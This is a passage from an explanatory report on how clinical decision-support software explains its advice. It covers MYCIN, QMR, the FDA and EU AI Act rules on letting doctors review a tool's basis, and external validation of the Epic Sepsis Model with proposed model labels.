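It was much harder for her to judge whether a rule was sound. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that the program treated every WHY as a question about which rule needed the information and what that rule would conclude. Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer WHY in any other sense and could not justify the rules themselves. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay soon after he joined the project on why one simple rule, about the antibiotic tetracycline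 and young children, was so difficult to understand. The rule gives only an age and an instruction, so a doctor has to know already that tetracycline can permanently stain growing teeth to see the reason for the age limit. The explanations were therefore complete only for readers who could supply the missing medical knowledge, which supports part of Blackman and Veerapen's doubt about explanations for non-specialists. The drug recommendations were even harder to question, because the team had at first written that part of MYCIN as ordinary program code, which the program could not explain in the way it explained a diagnosis.

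### Certainty factors

The 0.8 in Rule 037 is a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the rule's conditions, if certain, support its conclusion. It can range from −1, when the conclusion is certainly false, to 1, when it is certainly true. If the conditions were less than certain, the program multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of the weakest one. In the consultation above, the evidence that the organism grew with or without oxygen had a certainty of 0.8. If the doctor replied that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, Rule 037 would support the Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

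Sometimes two rules supported the same conclusion. The program then combined their factors, when both were positive, as follows:

combined factor = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1)

Certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 to full certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and the total can never exceed 1.

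A doctor who read MYCIN's certainty factors as probabilities would be misled. Suppose one finding alone would put the probability of a disease at 60% and another alone would put it at 50%, and the two findings are unrelated both in patients who have the disease and in those who don't. If half of all such patients have the disease, the second finding adds nothing, and the probability with both findings is 60%. If only one patient in ten has it, each finding is strong evidence, and together they raise the probability to about 93%. MYCIN's formula combines 0.6 and 0.5 into 0.8 in both cases, because it doesn't account for how common the disease is. The factors in the rules were also specialists' judgements of how strong the evidence was, and a certainty factor of 0.8, unlike a calibrated risk score, is not an estimate of how many such patients have the disease.

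### The 1979 comparison with human prescribers

A doctor could inspect MYCIN's reasoning and still not know how good its advice was. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the main test of the advice. A physician who did not know how MYCIN handled meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each recommended treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment the patients had received. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written each one or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the rater would have given the same treatment or thought it a reasonable alternative.

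| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five infectious-disease faculty | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
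| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues report a significant difference among the ten prescribers, which doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The raters also disagreed among themselves. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN recommended penicillin. Four raters had chosen the same drug, but the other four wanted a second drug with it and rejected MYCIN's choice. MYCIN's score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that a third of its advice was dangerous.

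The last column is a more objective measure, since the laboratory eventually identified the organisms. MYCIN never missed a treatable one. The human prescribers missed seven between them, five of them in a case of tuberculous meningitis. The doctors who had treated the patients, like MYCIN, missed none, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough.

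The researchers acknowledge that ten cases are very few, and the cases were chosen to be hard. For non-specialists, the more serious gap is that none of the doctors in the study used MYCIN. The resident had just finished six weeks in infectious diseases, and 45% of the ratings the resident received were "acceptable", so good advice could have helped considerably. Nobody tested whether a resident with MYCIN's advice would have prescribed better, or whether typing WHY and HOW would have exposed the cases where the program was wrong.

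### What physicians said they wanted

MYCIN's developers acknowledge in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they had relied on intuition and could not prove explanations made a difference without controlled studies in a clinic. In 1980 they surveyed doctors instead. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe report asking 146 physicians what a computer consultant should be able to do. The physicians rated each of 15 demands, and the researchers scored the answers from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

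| Demand on the program | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

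The lowest rating bears on who answers for the decision. These doctors wanted reasons from the program but did not want anyone to judge their practice by its advice.

Teach and Shortliffe conclude that doctors will reject a program that gives advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate. The survey doesn't quite support this. The two items on accuracy were about whether a program should *never* be wrong, and a doctor can sensibly answer no and still care a great deal about the error rate. The physicians never had to choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself, which is the choice that matters to London and other defenders of opaque systems. The sample also leaned towards people interested in the subject. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied out of 149 Stanford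 faculty and affiliated doctors. Still, the groups of physicians agreed closely on what they demanded, and those who filled in the questionnaire again after the course demanded more than before.

### Why MYCIN stayed out of the clinic

No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. Its developers could have tested it with patients at little extra cost, but they expected doctors to reject it for mundane reasons. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of typed questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the shared research machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. Most doctors also felt they didn't need help choosing antibiotics. Meanwhile, two of the project's infectious-disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the researchers had become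 more interested in building a new system.

The team had stopped developing MYCIN by late 1978. Over the next five years, new antibiotics changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's rules went out of date. Even a faithful explanation would not have revealed this. A doctor who typed WHY in 1983 would have seen exactly which rule the program was using, but not that specialists no longer followed it.

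The team applied some of these lessons to ONCOCIN, a program for managing chemotherapy that a Stanford clinic began using in 1981. It replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in. Using the program took five to seven minutes, and doctors could enter information in any order.

### The criticism of programs that act as oracles

Another group of developers came to think the whole format of these consultations was wrong. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) wrote about their own program, INTERNIST-1, which covered general internal medicine. They rejected the model in which the doctor hands the whole case to the program and waits passively for a diagnosis, and they partly blamed this ambitious design for doctors' reluctance to adopt diagnostic programs.

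Randolph Miller later explained the objection more fully in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010). He recalls that a full analysis took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time, much of it spent translating the case into the program's vocabulary and watching it work. Yet few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. Most need help with part of it, and an oracle makes no use of what they can already do.

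This criticism applies only partly to MYCIN. With WHY and HOW, the doctor could question the program, so she was less passive than someone who receives only an answer. But the program controlled which questions it asked and when. If she suspected an organism that the program had not named, she could ask about it at the end of the session, and the program could show why it had not used the rules that pointed to that organism. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, new users needed time to learn to phrase such questions so that the program could interpret them.

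Miller's group rebuilt INTERNIST-1 as Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of tools that answered narrower questions in seconds or minutes. One tool took a patient's findings and the diagnosis the doctor suspected, then listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and those she had not yet looked for. A doctor with no diagnosis in mind could enter a few findings. For a patient with fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, Miller reports a ranked list of 135 possibilities, headed by an infection of the heart's lining. The doctor then had to decide which to pursue.

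## Legal rules on letting a doctor review the basis for advice

American law now treats some software like QMR more leniently than software that reads scans, on condition that the doctor can check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside the definition escapes the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, and those rules can include clearance or approval before sale. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

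1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, or clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
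4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it when she decides about an individual patient.

Software that fails any one of these criteria is a device, which developers may still sell but the FDA regulates. In effect, Congress let the doctor's review replace the regulator's. That only makes sense if she can actually review the advice, so much depends on how the FDA interprets the fourth criterion. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, explains its interpretation. This guidance does not bind developers, who may meet the criterion in another way if the doctor can still review the basis for the advice.

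### Images and signals always make software a device

The first criterion depends only on what goes into the software. A program that analyses a scan, a photograph of a mole, an ECG tracing or a genetic sequence for a medical purpose is always a device, however well it explains its results. The fourth criterion therefore does not affect the legal status of the Mayo Clinic's ECG program, or of software that analyses mammograms or images of skin lesions.

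Two versions of much the same tool can be regulated differently. A program can suggest a follow-up based on a radiologist's written report of a suspicious breast lesion without being a device, because the report counts as medical information, but a program that finds the lesion in the mammogram is a device. Similarly, a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is what the FDA calls a pattern. The agency accepts that one sample and many lie on a continuum.

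The fourth criterion covers the software whose inputs a doctor can most easily inspect. She can read a potassium level or a list of symptoms and see whether the program has the right values. For images and signals, under the law, the FDA does the checking. She still needs to know the limits of a cleared program. Device makers must supply labelling with directions for use, but the fourth criterion doesn't require them to tell her anything more, because it is only a condition for exemption.

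### What the FDA recommends showing

For software that can qualify, the agency recommends giving the doctor this information:

- the purpose of the software, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general method, the data, the results of clinical studies and any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely
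- what is known and unknown about this patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected input

Most of this is the same for every patient, so it can go in the labelling, but the last item has to appear in the output. Together, the items help the doctor judge whether the system works in general, for patients like hers, and in this case.

In the FDA's view, one program that would pass lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. A doctor could use these details to trace a bad recommendation to a mistaken fact, much as she could have with MYCIN's HOW command. The agency also suggests giving the date or version of a guideline, which would help her notice outdated rules like MYCIN's.

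One program suggests follow-up after a woman's annual mammogram, based on her medical record and the radiologist's findings. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the label gives its purpose, users, patients and outputs. The FDA would still class it as a device, for three reasons. The doctor cannot tell which information the software takes from the record or the radiologist's report. The doctor also doesn't learn whether the developer kept the validation data separate from the development data, or how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density. Finally, the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation. Without knowing how many of the 100,000 cases involved women with dense breasts, the doctor can learn little from that total about a patient with dense breasts.

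Defenders of opaque systems, such as Durán and Jongsma, would presumably not count the missing variables as a fault. The FDA also wants some reasons specific to each case, though it doesn't expect the doctor to follow every step of the calculation.

Of two programs that rank drugs by searching a database of clinical studies, only the one for cancer meets the rules on letting a doctor review the basis for its advice. It identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, points out the studies that most closely match the patient, and adds the warnings from the drugs' labels. The program for depression doesn't meet the rules because it leaves out the full reports, the closest matches and the warnings. A doctor who received only its ranking couldn't check why the drugs were in that order.

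The amount of explanation needed depends on the intended user. The FDA asks for a description that this user can understand, and in its examples of software that meets this standard, the user has the time and training to assess the underlying guidelines or studies. This may be the most valuable part of the guidance for non-specialists. A developer who names family doctors as users cannot assume they know cancer trials as well as an oncologist does. The choice of user matters even more because the agency also counts dentists, nurses and social workers as health care professionals.

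It is much less clear how a developer could satisfy all this with a complex AI model. The FDA expects adequate background information in plain language, even if the software is complicated or proprietary, but its guidance mentions AI only in a list of possible methods. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA doesn't directly address how AI products could meet the criteria or how it will regulate medical chatbots for clinicians. The FDA also wants recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. According to Covington, this leaves developers of tools with novel data or proprietary algorithms unsure how the rules apply to them.

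### Why urgent decisions fail the test

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion whatever it displays. The FDA reasons that a professional who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias increases when she cannot adequately consider other information. Its examples of devices therefore include software that uses a patient's medical information to raise an alarm for stroke or sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Such alarms often run inside hospitals' record systems, for which another federal agency has written its own rules.

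A pair of examples in the guidance isolates the effect of time. One program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack. It uses her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The other has the same function but predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. Taking them through the four criteria gives this result:

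| Criterion | Risk of a future event | Risk in the next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met, since the inputs are facts and single test results | Met, for the same reason |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Recommendation to a professional | A single estimate, which the FDA tolerates if the software otherwise qualifies | The same kind of estimate, but the software does not otherwise qualify |
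| 4. Basis open to review | Met if the developer discloses the basis | Not met, because the decision is urgent |
| Outcome | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates it as a device |

The FDA doesn't explain why the second program fails, but the reason follows from its reading of the fourth criterion. The statute does not strictly exempt even the first program. The FDA promises only "enforcement discretion", meaning that it does not intend to apply the device rules, and it could withdraw that promise without a change in the law. The promise also lapses if the developer changes the inputs. For example, a version that added genomic data with no established relevance to the recommendation would remain under the agency's oversight.

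The two programs could show the doctor exactly the same information. With the longer-term estimate, she can repeat a blood pressure reading that looks unusual, read about the validation and discuss treatment at the next appointment, but with the 24-hour estimate, she has to decide now whether to send the patient to hospital. The rule therefore reflects a doctor's need for time as well as information to check advice.

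Critics have criticized the rule as vague and poorly supported. Another law firm's commentary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, calls the agency's position controversial because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and because the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aerospace institute. That paper is thin support, and experiments such as Dratsch's with mammograms would have been better evidence that doctors follow wrong suggestions, although they don't show how much worse urgency makes the problem. But the rule can be justified without evidence of bias, because a doctor who has no time to read the basis for a recommendation cannot review it.

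The vagueness is harder to defend because, as Covington observes, the FDA never defines when a decision is time-critical. Its examples apply the lenient treatment to an estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, and the strict treatment to a prediction, with no stated period, that a patient with heart failure will need to be hospitalized. An estimate of risk over the next week could be treated either way. The rule also depends only on the urgency of the decision, but a family doctor with ten minutes for each patient may have no time to read about validation even when nothing is urgent.

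### What changed from the 2022 guidance

In its previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA interpreted the third criterion as requiring a list of options, so a program that gave only one recommendation counted as a device. According to Covington, developers seemed to need a list even when only one option was clinically appropriate. The FDA still interprets the statute this way, but it now intends not to enforce the device rules in that situation if the software meets the other criteria. Cooley says the new guidance is also more permissive about risk scores, such as the cardiovascular estimate.

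One of the new examples is a program that, much like MYCIN, recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. MYCIN itself might still not have qualified, because a doctor treating meningitis can seldom delay treatment.

The change spares doctors from reading implausible options that a developer added to satisfy a regulator, but it can also remove real alternatives that might have reminded a doctor checking the advice of a diagnosis she had forgotten. Another example in the guidance allows a program to present one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the program has wrongly ruled out the true diagnosis, a non-specialist is the doctor least likely to notice. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't define how developers should establish that only one recommendation is appropriate.

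The other main change is that the agency now considers time pressure mainly when judging whether the doctor can review the basis for the advice. In 2022 it considered time pressure under the third criterion, which implied that an urgent recommendation was not really a recommendation. Several of the agency's examples still cite both criteria. Covington expects no practical difference, since urgent software remains regulated either way. The new arrangement is more logical, because an urgent recommendation is still advice that the doctor lacks the time to examine.

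The FDA made these changes without first asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for revisions that were more than minor. Developers and doctors can comment at any time, but they had no formal opportunity to ask for clearer definitions before the agency published the changes.

### Instructions and human oversight under the EU AI Act

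The European Union applies the duty to inform to the AI systems it regulates. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and an AI medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including imaging and decision-support software. The European duties will therefore apply to the mammogram, mole and ECG programs that the American test does not cover, and they contain no exception for urgent decisions.

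The European Commission's current text of *Article 13* requires providers to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The required contents overlap a good deal with the FDA's recommendations.

| Subject | FDA guidance, for exempt software | AI Act, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patients | Intended use, users and patients | Intended purpose and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups |
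| Inputs | Required inputs, how to obtain them and their quality | Specifications for input data, when appropriate |
| Development data | Enough detail to judge whether they represent the doctor's patients | Relevant information about training and test data, when appropriate |
| Accuracy | Study results, including patients for whom performance is untested or variable | Expected accuracy and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it |
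| The individual result | Patient-specific information, with missing or unexpected inputs | Information to help interpret or explain the output, where applicable |
| Changes over time | Date or version of guidelines used | Planned changes, maintenance, updates and expected lifetime |

Article 13 has stronger rules on changes over time but weaker ones on the individual patient. It also directs the instructions to "deployers", the organisations or people who use a system in their work. The deployer will usually be the hospital rather than the doctor, so the purchasing department could have the instructions while the doctor sees only an alert.

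*Article 14*, in the same European Commission text, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also, to the same extent, be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust such output too much. These abilities are useful, but they don't amount to reviewing the basis for a recommendation. A doctor who can override an alert and knows about automation bias may still have no idea whether that alert is wrong.

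Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind the makers of medical devices. They were due to apply to such products from August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The duties will apply to systems already on the market by that date only if their design later changes significantly. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before then can keep selling that model unchanged. A private clinic could therefore buy a system in 2029 that was launched in 2027 and lacks the instructions that Article 13 requires. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may matter for publicly run hospitals.

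The duties could also shrink before they take effect. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular AI Act requirements need not apply in full. This must not lower the overall level of protection. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents the industry, had wanted medical devices to follow device law alone, and was disappointed when the Omnibus kept them under the high-risk rules. A Commission proposal from December 2025 could still give the industry much of what it wanted. Taylor Wessing says it would make device law the main framework and leave the AI Act only a limited role.

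### Whether doctors can use what they are shown

Both sets of rules mostly govern what developers provide, and a doctor may receive all of it without being able to judge the advice any better. The American criterion depends on whether the developer intends the doctor to review the basis for the advice, regardless of whether she does. Few of the family doctors in Micocci's experiment resisted the AI's wrong diagnoses, and nobody knows whether a page about validation data would have helped them.

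The FDA warns against information overload, recommends giving priority to the information that matters most to the decision, and accepts that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they have met the criterion. But it doesn't specify which developers need testing or what they should measure. They could easily ask doctors whether the explanation was clear, but the answers would show very little about whether it helped the doctors catch errors.

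A more demanding test would use doctors from the intended group and include some wrong recommendations with faults they could spot in the display, such as an outdated laboratory result or a patient younger than anyone in the validation study. The developer would compare doctors who had the information with doctors who did not, and count how many wrong recommendations each group rejected and how many right ones it kept. If family doctors did no better with the information, it would be hard to argue that they could independently review the basis for the product's recommendations. Under the present rules, however, a developer that considers its product exempt does not have to submit it to the FDA before sale, so people outside the company may never learn whether it ran such a test.

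*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the same difficulty with Article 14, whose requirements concern what people can understand and do. An inspector can read a manual to confirm that it warns about automation bias, but she has to study doctors to find out whether they heed the warning.

Rules about disclosure are still worth having. A doctor cannot review information she never receives, and a hospital committee with more time can use it to decide whether to buy the product. Regulators can also check a label far more easily than they can run an experiment. The FDA's mammogram example suggests that the agency's criterion has some force, since the criterion would catch a product with a large dataset and a respectable-looking label.

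However, developers put a doctor at risk when they disclose information she cannot realistically use, because a printed warning can make her error harder to excuse in court. Results from usability tests with similar doctors would give the judge some evidence of how obvious the problem was.

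## The Epic sepsis alarm and labels that state a model's limits

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, which is hard to recognise early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record, including any antibiotics, to give a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

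Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the claim at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had supplied none of the development data. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63.

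### What a ward doctor could infer from one alert

A doctor who has just received an alert can learn more from the counts than from an AUC. The counts are calculated from the Michigan study's figures for an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range.

| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
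| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |
| Share with sepsis | 12% | 5% | 7% |

An average patient on these wards had about a 7% chance of developing sepsis. An alert raised it to 12%, so a doctor had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. That is enough reason to examine a patient, but not to start antibiotics without any other sign of infection. The model missed two thirds of the cases, so the chance fell only to 5% when no alert came, and it was a mistake for a doctor to feel reassured.

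Most of the correct alerts also concerned patients whom staff were already treating. Only 183 of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, or one in every 38 of all patients with an alert. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic cited the same 183 patients in the model's favour, since doctors might otherwise have missed them. Whether finding one such patient justifies 38 examinations depends on how long an examination takes and what else the doctor would have done with the time.

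Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would miss even more than the two thirds of sepsis patients already missed. The AUC of 0.63 summarizes performance across all thresholds, so choosing a different one would not improve it.

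### What users could not know about the model

Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and it supplied an information sheet. But the customer is the hospital, and a doctor on the ward could not have told from the published accuracy figure which patients it covered, what Epic had counted as sepsis, or how many alerts came after treatment had begun.

Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health organisations that it did not name, so a doctor on a cancer ward had no way to judge whether those patients resembled hers. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* examined more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals because earlier studies had found that the model's performance varied so much between hospitals. If the doctor receives an alert about a patient with leukaemia, she cannot justify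 either dismissing it or acting on it with an accuracy figure that may come from people with broken hips.

Epic's definition of sepsis caused more trouble. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, on how the company built the model. Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital billing, which varies between hospitals and even between departments. It also dated the start of the illness to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it, and it probably had few examples of the cases they overlooked. A doctor who counts a low score as evidence against sepsis is relying on the model where its training was weakest. The company and the researchers had measured different things,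 and Singh didn't accuse Epic of a calculation error. A doctor who saw only the AUC could not know that the measures differed.

Researchers took longer to investigate the timing of the alerts. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) returned to Michigan's records and examined 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's performance three times, changing only which scores they counted.

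| Scores counted | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those that also came before staff ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The same software's apparent performance ranges from excellent in the top row to useless in the bottom row. A 5% chance of sepsis after an alert is about what a doctor would get by picking patients at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition, so a developer who counts every score up to that point credits the model with detecting what doctors had already noticed.

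Part of the fall occurs simply because the record contains less information early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, as one would expect if it relied partly on those orders.

This makes a late alert misleading. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection, takes blood cultures and starts antibiotics, and the alarm goes off an hour later. The model may have responded to her prescription, even though the alert looks like independent confirmation. If she then writes in the notes that the alert supports continuing the antibiotics, she may be counting her own suspicion twice.

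### The second version of the model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and failing organs. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company as saying that this definition did not exist when Epic developed the first model.

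The new version performs much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, the AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, so the new version had largely overcome its predecessor's worst fault.

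A doctor still needs local figures to interpret an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospital at Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14, whereas the Emory hospitals in Georgia would set it at 37. A score of 20 would therefore set off the alarm at Michigan but not at Emory. At those thresholds, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. The score is also not a probability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, and they point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

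Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count has not come back. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition in that first hour without a blood count, so the model could not reliably warn doctors about them. Every emergency doctor should know this, so that they aren't reassured when there is no alert in the first hour.

Both versions share a gap that researchers cannot easily close. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it in 2026, counts only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everybody missed is therefore counted as not having it, and an alert about her is counted as false. Their study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

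### A one-page label for a model

A group at Duke University in North Carolina proposed a remedy for this sort of ignorance a year before the first Michigan study. They had built a model that predicted, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital, and they meant it to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. During planning, somebody asked whether it could also be used to decide who should go to intensive care. The team remembered a model from 2015 that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients had survived because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the score to decide who went there might have withheld the treatment that kept them alive.

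Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, responded with a "Model Facts" label, a single page modelled on the product information for food and drugs. The table below lists its seven parts, with entries for the first Epic model drawn from the published research in the right-hand column. This example is illustrative, and neither Epic nor the hospital issued it.

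| Part of the label | What belongs there | Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | Which model this is, and where it runs | Epic Sepsis Model, version 1, University of Michigan hospitals |
| Summary | What the model predicts, and for whom | Risk of sepsis in adult inpatients, updated every 15 minutes |
| Mechanism | How the model arrives at its score | Weighted sum of items in the record, including antibiotics. Developed on 405,000 encounters at three unnamed organisations, with sepsis taken from billing codes |
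| Validation and performance | How well it works, especially on local patients | In 2018–2019, alerts in 18% of stays. One flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Two thirds of cases had no alert |
| Uses and directions | The task the model is for | A prompt to examine the patient |
| Warnings | Uses to avoid | No alert does not rule out sepsis. An alert after you have ordered cultures or antibiotics is not a second opinion. Do not read the score as a percentage |
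| Other information | Publications and further details | Links to the validation studies |

Sendak and colleagues note that publications about models rarely discuss directions or warnings. Their example label, written for a different sepsis model, warns doctors against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, using it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, and letting it assign treatment automatically. A non-specialist would find these parts of the label hardest to supply for herself. She can see that a patient is in intensive care, but without the label she has no way of knowing that this affects whether she should use the model.

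The differences between the four health systems in the 2026 study suggest that it is essential for the label to state the locale. Sendak and colleagues want a new label each time a hospital adopts a model, with results from that hospital's own patients, and an updated label when the model changes. They also want a committee to approve the label, much as hospital committees oversee the use of drugs. All this costs money, and a small hospital may see too few cases of sepsis in a year to measure the model's performance precisely.

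An accurate label can also mislead. Epic's information sheet already stated an AUC. A label that repeated the figure without saying who had sepsis and when the scores were taken would have made a misleading impression look more official. Sendak and colleagues argue that the AUC gives a clinician who receives an alert nothing to act on, because it does not account for how common the disease is. She can act on the line "one flagged patient in eight had sepsis", for the reasons given earlier about predictive value.

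Specialists seem to want this kind of information too. In 2019 Carrie Cai and colleagues studied 21 pathologists who used an AI assistant for prostate cancer. According to the summary in *DR-LabStack* (Xu, Liu and Liang, 2026), the pathologists needed to know the model's general limitations and its design objective, beyond any explanation of individual decisions. A design objective is what the developers were trying to achieve, such as missing as few cancers as possible even if that means more false alarms. Epic's customers would have learned a lot from an honest statement that its model predicts which patients clinicians will treat and bill for sepsis, and they would have had reason to question the model before buying it.

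### The federal disclosure rule and the proposal to remove it

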